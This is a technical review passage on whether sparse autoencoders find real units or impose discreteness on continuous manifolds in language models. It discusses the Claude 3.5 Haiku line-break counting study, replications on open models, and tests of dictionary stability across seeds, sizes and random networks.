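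Single latents typically rose and fell smoothly along part of a manifold and overlapped with others. On the temperature curve, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026) shows a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that fires at one end, and another for extreme heat that fires at the other. Someone reading the two labels in a list of 32,768 would have no hint that they belong to one scale. On the curve for years, most autoencoders had some latents that carried information about the decade and others that fired every ten years, on a particular final digit. These don't divide the curve into stretches. They may well reflect how the network handles written numbers, in which case the autoencoder didn't introduce the division into digits.

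The best evidence for invented boundaries comes from a comparison on the weekday manifold. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points from the space around it and coloured each one by its most active latent. TopK autoencoders divided the space by angle, while the original type divided it along straight lines. The network was the same in both cases, so at least the shape of these boundaries comes from the tool. This fits the argument in *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) that each type of autoencoder builds in assumptions about how a network encodes concepts, and can miss concepts that don't meet them. But having a separate latent for each weekday may simply be correct, since Gupta and colleagues found that weekdays in the same model form seven clusters.

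I would be wary of reading too much into the exact degree of dilution.

The prompts are unusual text, such as a sentence that gives a colour's hexadecimal code. Dorrell found that a GPT-2 autoencoder met the conditions for an optimal dictionary on text like its training data, but violated them more often as the text became less like that data, as with computer code. The latents might therefore overlap less on everyday sentences about colours.

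### What good reconstruction guarantees

Bhalla and colleagues point out that if the reconstruction is good, the strengths must still preserve the manifold's geometry, because the decoder rebuilds the activation from them alone. If two activations are a distance D apart and each reconstruction is within ε of its original, the reconstructions are at least D − 2ε apart. Two shades of blue whose activations differ by much more than the error therefore can't have the same strengths. Whether the strengths are organised in a way that a person can use remains an open question.

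The guarantee holds only to the extent that the reconstruction is accurate. An autoencoder that explains 87 per cent of the variance has a typical error of about 36 per cent of an activation's typical distance from the average. An error of that size could obscure fine distinctions along a curve, unless most of it lies in other directions.

Individual decoder directions matched poorly from one autoencoder to another, as they can between training runs, but the patterns of strengths on points from a given manifold were closely aligned. A list of latents may therefore be a poor guide to what the dictionary has preserved.

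Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this organisation also explains why steering with a single latent often works badly. Adding 1 to the strength of the latent at 0 degrees moves an activation at 90 degrees on the circle from (0, 1) to (1, 1), which is at 45 degrees but 41 per cent too far from the centre. Moving along the circle requires turning one latent down while turning another up.

### Putting the pieces back together

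If a manifold is spread over many latents, researchers can try to find the group afterwards. Similar decoder directions are an unreliable clue, because latents on distant stretches of a curve may point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues use the pattern of which latents fire together. For each token, they set sᵢ to +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

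p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents. hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j are linked after controlling for all the others. The two tend to fire together if the coupling is positive and to exclude each other if it is negative.

Latents on the same manifold can have positive or negative couplings. Latents that act as coordinates should fire together, whereas latents for "cold" and "hot" should almost never fire together, because they represent different parts of the same scale. The method therefore groups latents by the size of their couplings and ignores the sign. It then checks whether each group's activation strengths vary mainly in a few dimensions, as they should on a manifold.

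On the synthetic data, the groups matched the true manifolds well, even for autoencoders that hadn't achieved compact capture. In Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, representing how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

The comparison with other measures covered only three latents for each of three manifolds. Ising couplings separated the manifolds clearly, while cosine similarity and ordinary correlation did not. But a much simpler measure also worked: the probability that one latent fires given that another does. The Ising model may therefore not be necessary.

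Dilution is also the hardest case for the method. In theory, shattering produces mostly negative couplings and compact capture mostly positive ones, but diluted groups have a mixture of both and no clear boundaries. A latent that responds to parts of several manifolds can link unrelated groups. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround, and Goodfire, where most of them work, doubts that regrouping latents afterwards is the most efficient way to find manifolds. Goodfire has also developed block-sparse methods, whose units are multidimensional subspaces.

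## What did the study of a model counting characters show?

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the production model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. They described the mechanism in terms of both discrete latents and continuous geometry.

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so the model frequently has to predict line breaks in training. It can't see the margin as a person can, because it receives only tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain. One test prompt had a limit of 50 characters, and its last line began "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, over the limit, so the model should start a new line. In a companion prompt about element 50, "tin"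 fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

For larger tests, the researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones between words, at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. Haiku inferred each width from the text, and by the third line it predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

The two descriptions of the mechanism run in parallel:

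| Step | In latents | In geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Characters so far | Ten latents with overlapping ranges | A position on a curve in six dimensions |
| Width of the line | Latents that fire on line breaks | A position on a second curve |
| Characters remaining | Latents that fire near the end of a line | How well the two positions match after a rotation |
| Does the next word fit? | Latents that fire only if the word is too long | Which side of a flat boundary the activation is on |

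### Ten latents

Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose latents span several layers. They averaged every latent's strength at each character count to find the ones that track position. Ten latents had smooth profiles that varied strongly with the count. These latents tile the range of counts with a good deal of overlap. For example, one fires between about 35 and 55 characters into a line, and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two of the ten are active, and latents for later positions cover wider ranges.

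Gurnee and colleagues compare these latents to the brain's place cells, and the latents for the end of the line to boundary cells, which fire at a certain distance from a wall. The widening ranges also resemble the way brains represent large numbers less finely than small ones. The analogy is suggestive, but it can't show that the network has ten units for position, because the latents are part of the dictionary, while place cells are part of the brain itself.

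### A curve with ripples

A simple linear readout after layer 1 predicts the character count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then tested whether the model stores the count along a single direction, as this result might suggest. They averaged the layer 2 activations at each count from 1 to 150 and found that the six directions in which these averages varied most held 95 per cent of their variance. In the first three directions, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix. The 95 per cent applies only to the averages, which leave out most of the variation between individual tokens.

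A straight line would be a poor way to store so many counts. Neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, so the activation for 150 would have to be much longer than the activation for 1. The network rescales activations between layers, which makes such differences in length hard to use. A curve through several dimensions can keep the counts apart while the activations stay similar in length.

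The curve also ripples, because six dimensions are too few for the job. Suppose that 150 points around a circle should each resemble only their closest neighbours. As with the months of the year, the pattern of similarities is a sum of waves, and a narrow peak takes many waves of nearly equal size. Five dimensions have room for a constant and the two slowest waves. The similarity of two points separated by an angle x is then roughly

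(1 + 2 cos x + 2 cos 2x) / 5

The similarity is 1 for a point and itself, 0 for points 30 places apart and −0.25 for points 45 places apart. It returns to 0 at 60 places and reaches 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle, 75 places away. Engineers call this rebound ringing. Gurnee and colleagues found it in the averaged activations, in classifiers trained to read the count, and in the latents' decoder directions. It also appeared when they simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracting its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelling the rest. They describe the rippled curve as optimal, but that depends on a pattern of similarity they assumed the model needs.

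A smooth curve is a fair description of how the model represents character counts, even though the curve covers only 150 whole numbers. When the researchers trained a classifier to pick the exact count from activations after layer 1, its typical error was five characters. The model's representations of 42 and 43 must therefore overlap heavily, whereas the weekday circle consists of seven separate clusters.

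### Turning one curve against another

To detect the end of a line, the model uses attention heads to compare the character count with the line's width. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head computes one vector from the current token and one from each earlier token, and it copies mainly from the earlier tokens whose vectors have a large dot product with the current token's vector.

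At each line break, the model represents the width of the line that just ended, using a separate curve from the one for the current character count. In the model's ordinary activations, the two curves are only weakly aligned, with a maximum cosine similarity of about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found that the weights of one attention head, which they call a boundary head, raise the maximum to almost 1 and shift the alignment so that each count best matches a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer produced almost no alignment.

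A single circle is enough to show why this works. Put the count i at the angle ωi and the width k at the angle ωk, where ω is the angle per character. If the head turns the count by a further ωε, the dot product is

cos(ω(i + ε − k))

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width. With a single direction instead of a circle, the dot product would be proportional to i × k. For a width of 50, that keeps growing as the line gets longer and has no peak near the end. On the rippled curve, the head has to turn each wave by a different amount. Gurnee and colleagues show that a linear map can do this if the curve is made of waves, but an arbitrary curve that bends just as much wouldn't generally allow it.

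A single boundary head can't measure the distance precisely. For example, one head's output is about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and each one's output varies most over a different range of distances. Each head's outputs lie nearly on a straight line, but the sum across heads traces a curve in two dimensions, with a different point for each distance.

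These heads match boundary cells more closely than the latents do, because the heads are parts of the network. They also complicate the claim that the discreteness is artificial, since the network itself divides the distance to the end of the line among a few components with overlapping ranges. It builds the curve for the character count in a similar way. Five heads in the first layer each contribute something close to a straight ray, and the curve appears only in their sum. One of them favours counts of roughly 5 to 20 while the line is about four tokens long or less. Several tokens later its default is about 40, which it raises if the recent tokens are long and lowers if they are short. So a smooth curve in the activations can come from rather coarse parts, although these five heads don't correspond one to one with the ten latents.

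Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the expected next word in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real data, this boundary ranked a random case that needed a line break above a random case that didn't 91 per cent of the time.

### Changing the count

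To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace containing it from one early layer. Predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same size.

In a more precise test, the researchers altered the count in the aluminium prompt. They subtracted the average activation for 42 characters from the activation at "called", added the average for another count, and changed the preceding word to match. They did this in three adjacent early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. A similar substitution in a two-dimensional subspace worked for the number of characters remaining.

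They also used the mechanism to create what they call visual illusions. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in records of code changes they attend to the symbol pair "@@", which marks the start of a block of changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium prompt without changing the length of the line, those heads attended to it as well, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break.

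They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same place. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and a break usually remained the model's top prediction. A few pairs, most of them associated with code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||", disrupted the prediction badly. Pairs that diverted the counting heads' attention more also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

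The illusions are good evidence for the role of the heads, since the researchers predicted the effect of "@@" from what the heads do elsewhere. They don't favour the curve over the latents, because both descriptions include the same heads. The substitutions slightly favour the curve, because they show that six dimensions are enough to control the behaviour and that the researchers can set the count without referring to any latent.

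### Kinks in the rebuilt curve

Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the ten latents alone, averaged the results at each character count, and plotted them beside the original averages. The two curves lay close together, but the rebuilt one had mild kinks near the latents' decoder directions.

The kinks come from one latent taking over from another. If one latent's strength fell steadily while the next one's rose, the reconstruction would move in a straight line between their decoder directions and turn a corner at each. The strengths of the real latents rise and fall more like sine waves, which bends the path between the corners and makes them less sharp.

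This is a small but clear case of the dictionary adding a boundary, because the model's own curve has no special points at those ten places. Little information is lost, since ten latents reproduce 150 averages well. Ten is also fewer than the twelve latents needed to represent six dimensions with opposed pairs. But the averages may hide larger errors on single tokens. The substitution experiments used averages of real activations rather than reconstructions, so they don't show whether the kinks would move any line breaks.

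Larger dictionaries also didn't divide the curve more finely. Crosscoders of three sizes learned position latents with very similar ranges, so Gurnee and colleagues consider this division "in some sense canonical" and think the fixed starting point of every line may anchor it. They take this as evidence that the runaway tiling Michaud and colleagues worried about doesn't happen here. They did find some feature splitting among three latents that covered roughly the same stretch of 20 to 45 characters. One fired at all line widths, another fired more on wide lines, and the third fired more near the end of the line.

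### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the latents and the curve are two descriptions of the same object. Apart from reconstruction error, the strengths of the ten latents and the position on the curve determine each other. An attention head's effect can likewise be written as a table of interactions between latents or as a rotation.

The description in latents may be equivalent to the geometric one, but it is much longer. With ten latents for the count and, say, ten for the width, a boundary head has 100 pairwise interactions. For example, the latent for lines 40 to 60 characters long would interact strongly with the one for a count of 35 to 50. In geometric terms, the head turns one curve by a few characters. Gurnee and colleagues say that discrete latents "shatter the model into many pieces". They call the extra length a complexity tax because the account in latents,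 though it may be true, makes the mechanism look more complicated than it is.

This is a milder criticism than falsification, and it seems to be the one their evidence supports. The latents misplace the curve only slightly, but they don't show that the ten belong together and have an order, which a reader needs to know to see the rotation.

On the other hand, the researchers probably wouldn't have found the curve without the latents. They first trained classifiers and swapped activations, but made little progress. At first they looked for single directions, hadn't thought to separate the current count from the line's width, and didn't expect the width to be stored only at line breaks. The latents led them to the right quantities. Several counting latents were often active together at different strengths, which made the researchers suspect a manifold.

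Even then, the latents were hard to interpret. The team saw dozens that had something vaguely to do with line breaks, and couldn't tell them apart by browsing the texts that activated them. The latents' roles became clear only when the researchers ran them on the synthetic text, where they knew the exact count at every token. This test requires a quantity that someone can name and measure. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and gets difficult for concepts that are hard to parametrise. They relied on latents alone for the more semantic parts of the task, such as choosing the word "aluminum". They also left open how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

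### The same curve in open models

The original study covered one model, whose weights are not public. Sinii and Balagansky repeated much of it on open models in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), using 1,000 web documents. Gemma 2 9B predicted 77.9 per cent of the line breaks correctly and Qwen3-8B 62.5 per cent. Size alone didn't explain the results, since the largest GPT-2 got 19.7 per cent right and the much smaller Pythia-410m got 63.8 per cent. In the models that did well, the average activations again formed a smooth, ordered curve. It was flatter than Haiku's, with 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in three dimensions, and the count was usually easiest to read somewhat later in the network.

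They also examined public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2. Many of the latents that varied most with position had hill-shaped profiles, and the peaks of the top 20 spanned almost the whole line in each model. The original latents came from a crosscoder, but ordinary sparse autoencoders evidently break up the count in much the same way.

The study checked reconstruction by projecting the average activations onto the space spanned by the chosen latents' directions. For Llama and Gemma, the result nearly overlapped the original curve. This check is weaker than it looks because a projection, unlike an autoencoder, can use any mixture of those directions, including negative amounts, so it couldn't have revealed kinks. All the text also had the same width of 150 characters, so a latent that fires at 140 might be tracking the characters so far or the ten that remain.

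Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, ran a causal test on Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the three main dimensions of the count curve raised the model's average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 characters to 22.5, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then trained the model to move its activations towards a perfect helix, without training it on where to break lines. Over all widths up to 300, its error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3.

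Two of the researchers' controls weaken this evidence for the helix. Training the model to place the count correctly along a single straight direction worked nearly as well, with an error of 7.9. When the researchers copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the benefit came from changes elsewhere in the activations. An idealised curve, like a list of latents, can leave out things that the network uses.

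The rotating heads also appear in another model. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, two of whom worked on the original study, found three heads in Llama 3.1 70B that count down to the end of a sentence of a requested length. When the model instead had to infer the length of a string from earlier examples, the same heads compared two aligned curves, one for the target length and one for the current position, with the same ringing. The heads also responded near the ends of DNA sequences, tweets and table cells. The researchers found all this without a sparse dictionary, although they already knew what kind of structure to look for.

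Someone who starts from the latents' labels may have more trouble finding their role in counting. Sinii and Balagansky compared the position latents with their automatically generated labels and found that the labels often sounded plausible but missed this role. This is unsurprising, because passages at the same distance from the last line break may have no subject or wording in common.

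## Are the units found in the network or made by the dictionary?

In the study of line breaks, crosscoders of three sizes divided the character count in much the same way, which is some evidence that the division comes from the network. Researchers have tested whole dictionaries for similar agreement by changing the dictionary's size, its random starting weights, its encoder, and the network it is trained on. How much a disagreement proves depends on whether the data allow only one answer.

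### When only one dictionary fits

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would rule out every version of it but one. *LLM activation space is spiky* illustrates the idea with eight features in a three-dimensional space. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie on eight rays, and a dictionary that reconstructs each activation exactly with one latent must contain those eight directions. If two features can be active, the activations fill the flat wedges between pairs of rays. Most of the space is still empty, and the original directions stand out because many wedges meet there. If three can be active, the wedges become solid cones. When the eight directions point all around the origin, these cones cover the whole space. Many other sets of eight directions would also produce cones that cover it, so knowing which parts of the space the activations occupy is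 no longer enough to identify the dictionary.

The uniqueness theorem by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg requires that few features are active at once, that their directions aren't too entangled, and that they occur in varied combinations. Real activations may not meet these conditions. For example, two features that always occur together at the same strengths can't be distinguished from one feature whose direction is their sum.

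A continuous feature can also violate the conditions. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle and a dictionary covers it with eight evenly spaced latents. Rotating all eight latents by 10 degrees gives a different dictionary with exactly the same loss.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested a related case on synthetic data. They placed 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane, and made each data point by adding up eight features. Autoencoders with different random starting weights agreed almost perfectly on the 80 features outside the plane. For the 20 in the plane, a match found in one run reappeared in another only about a quarter of the time.

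Even if there is a unique answer, training may not find it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the data contained enough information to recover nearly all the features. A BatchTopK autoencoder recovered only three features, although it explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and three other types recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

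### What changes when the dictionary grows

Feature splitting gave the first reason to doubt that the units are found in the network. Bricken and colleagues identified a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that became three latents in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits, and one for encoded ordinary text. Splitting alone doesn't show that the units are artificial, since a network might well distinguish all three cases.

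Feature absorption is harder to defend. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a general latent for words starting with "L" alongside a specific one for "lion". The general latent may then fail to activate on "lion".

The sparsity penalty explains why, just as it favoured "puppy" over "dog" plus "young". If the network represents "lion" as the sum of one direction for the initial "L" and another for everything else about the word, a single latent along the sum gives a lower loss than two latents. The "L" latent then becomes a latent for words that start with "L" except "lion". The network has no such exception in this example, so the dictionary created this boundary, and curves played no part in it.

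In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked more generally whether a dictionary could be the one correct list of units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they called stitching. If the reconstruction improved, the new latent carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. If it got worse, the latent duplicated information already in the smaller dictionary, and they swapped it with its counterparts there instead of adding it. A latent usually improved the reconstruction if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller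 dictionary was below 0.7.

By that measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One of them responded to "make sure", and no latent in the smallest dictionary closely matched it. The smallest dictionary therefore leaves some things out, rather than only describing the same things more coarsely. But this result is not very surprising for a dictionary of 768 latents in a space of 768 dimensions, and Leask and colleagues didn't test dictionaries with millions of latents.

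Training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first can test whether the first one's latents break down into smaller parts. In one experiment, this "meta-autoencoder" described 49,152 latents using 2,304 meta-latents, about four for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital "E". Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size.

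The evidence against atomicity seems weaker than the evidence against completeness. The meta-autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, and what it missed may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The breakdown would also look much the same if the network had a single feature for Einstein whose direction lay near those for "scientist" and "German" because the concepts are related. Leask and colleagues don't claim to know whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

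### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then used an algorithm to pair the latents one-to-one across the two dictionaries so as to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both paired with the same counterpart, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

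Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared between the two runs. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30 per cent. After nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of a typical dictionary's latents appeared in no other run. These unshared latents usually fired less often and were harder to explain, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run responded to fragments of longer, often foreign words.

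Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing activations rather than a list of the features a model really uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison with 96 runs on GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears. Their test was more lenient because it required only a similar decoder direction. The average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, and most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never.

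| Encoder | Average active latents | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of other runs | Latents in at most 5% of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Longer training reduced the instability, but with TopK about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Removing these latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial things, such as capital letters or fragments of words. The seed problem is therefore considerably less serious than Paulo and Belrose's figures suggest if the main aim is to find what matters to the network's output.

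### Could several dictionaries be equally right?

Bhalla and colleagues reply differently to the seed results in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, pointing out that several tilings of one manifold can be equally valid, as with the eight latents on the circle. If so, two runs could disagree about every latent even though both found the same real structure.

The argument is sound, but it can't explain a large number of mismatches on simple curves. If at least four latents are evenly spaced around a circle, any direction in the circle's plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.707. Every latent would therefore pass the 0.7 test however the second dictionary was rotated. The same arithmetic suggests that the unstable latents for Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic plane had also picked up components from outside the plane.

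The reply is more convincing for features that span many dimensions. Suppose two dictionaries each describe the same ten-dimensional space with opposed pairs of latents along ten perpendicular axes, and each set of axes is oriented at random. Only about 16 per cent of the latents would have a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, even though both dictionaries describe the space perfectly.

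Gerasimov and colleagues found some support for this in GPT-2. The decoder directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable ones, and the main directions from one run also accounted well for the unstable latents of another. But by their measure, the unstable latents still occupied about 60 per cent of the 768 available dimensions, far more than a simple curve for temperature or colour would. The instability therefore has some structure, but these results don't establish whether manifolds cause it.

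Researchers have also tried to make dictionaries more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues review methods that tie decoder directions to typical data points, put the latents in a fixed order, combine several autoencoders, or train on text generated by the model. Their own method pools latents from many runs, removes duplicates, keeps those that reappear most often, and briefly trains the resulting dictionary. These dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones.

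This kind of consistency is convenient but isn't necessarily evidence about the network. If everyone used the same seed, their dictionaries would agree perfectly just because they shared it. Google's original Gemma Scope collection used one seed throughout, as its makers told Paulo and Belrose, so agreement between its dictionaries is weaker evidence than it seems. Pooling is better in this respect because it keeps latents that independent runs had already found.

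### What each encoder can pick out

These runs could also agree and still be wrong in the same way, because they use the same type of encoder. Hindupur and colleagues worked out which inputs can activate a latent in each type. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the encoder works best if a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. TopK latents divide the space mainly by angle, and because TopK activates a fixed number of them per input, it suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

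If a network stores temperature along a straight line, for example, a ReLU latent can be active above or below some temperature, but not only on mild days, because its score rises or falls steadily along the line. A ReLU dictionary therefore can't cut a straight line into many short stretches, though it can do this to a curve.

*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports experimental results that agree with the analysis. On clusters of points in a plane, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had no latent that matched any cluster a flat boundary couldn't isolate. On clusters of different dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, TopK SAEs made large errors on clusters with more dimensions than the number of latents they could activate at once. Similar failures appeared in a small language model trained on formal languages and in the image model DINOv2.

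They also designed an encoder, SpaDE, that avoids both problems. It gives each latent a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and computes the strengths from the squared distances between the activation and the prototypes. Sparsemax then makes the strengths add up to 1 and sets most of them to zero. A latent can now fire only near its own prototype, so a latent for mild days is possible. SpaDE picked out concepts that the other encoders missed, but it did so by tiling the manifolds with local latents. An encoder that misses fewer concepts may therefore make a continuous quantity look more discrete.

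### Random networks and random directions

Another way to test how much of a dictionary comes from the network is to remove what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 latents, then used each explanation to judge which of the marked tokens had actually activated that latent.

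In many settings, especially with the larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones. Replacing each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred lowered the scores almost to chance.

The likely reason is that the text itself is sparse. Most words are rare, and a random network still preserves information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can find a latent for "man" even in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues did find one important difference between trained and random networks. In later layers, latents in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while latents in random networks remained tied to one or a few. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random copy of GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply. A good label is therefore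 poor evidence that a latent belongs to the network, and reappearance across seeds is rather better.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in one version and the encoder weights in another. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above.

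The soft-frozen version did almost as well as full training. With JumpReLU, it explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for full training. With BatchTopK, its latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. It was also about as good for editing facts, such as changing the country that the model gives for Paris.

However, this version is not random. Training can still give a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, which leaves a lot of freedom in 2,304 dimensions. The completely frozen versions are the fairer control. They explained only about 60 per cent of the variance but still did surprisingly well on some tests. At one setting, the single best latent from a frozen decoder identified concepts such as sentiment with 70 per cent accuracy, the same as after full training. With tens of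 thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

The soft-frozen result may also help explain the seed comparisons. Suppose a latent in each of two runs has a component of 0.8 along its own random starting direction and 0.6 along a learned direction that is the same in both runs. Random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so the similarity between the two latents is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and they count as different under the usual test. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary training often leaves latents near their starting points. This can't be true of all latents, since about half of those in GPT-2 reappeared in almost every run.

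Choosing the best of many latents is an old statistical problem, and Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a standard remedy called knockoffs. For each latent, the method creates a fake one that has the same correlations with the other latents but was made without looking at the labels. A classifier then receives the real and fake latents together. If wⱼ is the weight it gives to latent j and vⱼ the weight it gives to the fake, the latent's score is

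|wⱼ| − |vⱼ|

A useless latent is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive scores are due to chance, and the method uses this estimate to set its threshold.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents from one layer of Pythia 70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, allowing about 10 per cent of the selected latents to be false discoveries. The method selected 129. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 per cent are noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't support this, because it measures only whether a latent helps to predict if a review is positive. A good latent for Korean text would fail. The classifier also tends to pick one latent from a group that carries the same information, so it could reject most of the latents along a diluted manifold. The fake latents are also imperfect,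 because the method assumes bell-shaped distributions, while most latents are usually at zero.

### Giraffes or fifty variables

The controls can reveal units that come from the text or from chance. A harder case is a latent that reappears in every run and has a clear meaning, but that the network doesn't use in its computation. Interpretability researchers have debated a thought experiment about this case.

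Suppose a network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers convert the request into fifty graded variables, such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers draw whatever the variables describe, without using the concept "giraffe". If someone sets the variables to describe a unicorn, the network will draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

Suppose we train a sparse autoencoder on the second half, using many requests for different animals. Animal types are sparse because each request names only one, while the fifty variables are not, since all of them matter for every drawing. The dictionary will probably contain latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". Each latent would be easy to label and might well reappear with every seed. But someone who read the list would conclude that the network draws by looking up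 animal types, and would not expect it to be able to draw a unicorn.

This is perhaps the most direct argument that sparse autoencoders impose discreteness, because the network's variables are continuous and the categories come from how people make requests. But it is only a thought experiment, and its strength depends on how similar language models are to the drawing network.

One reply is that a language model does thousands of different things. The variables for drawing animals are inactive while it translates Latin or writes code, so they are sparse across all its tasks even if they are all active together during a drawing. The dictionary also has to share its latents among these tasks. It may not have room for a thousand animal types, in which case it would do better to use fifty latents for the fifty variables. But training still favours few active latents, so whether the dictionary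 learns the variables or the animal types depends on its size and on how many latents can be active at once.

Sparsity doesn't always favour combined categories either. Suppose a network has two sets of features, such as colours and shapes, and a scene contains m colours and m shapes in every combination. Separate latents for colours and shapes would require 2m active latents, while latents for coloured shapes would require m². The combined latents are sparser when m is 1 (1 active instead of 2), but the separate latents are sparser when m is 3 (6 instead of 9).

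*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, accepts this point but denies that it solves the problem. The network might use the combined features because they suit its later computations, even where separate ones are sparser. The post distinguishes features of the activations, which explain statistical patterns in a layer, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. An autoencoder trained on one layer receives only that layer's activations, so it cannot tell the two kinds of feature apart.

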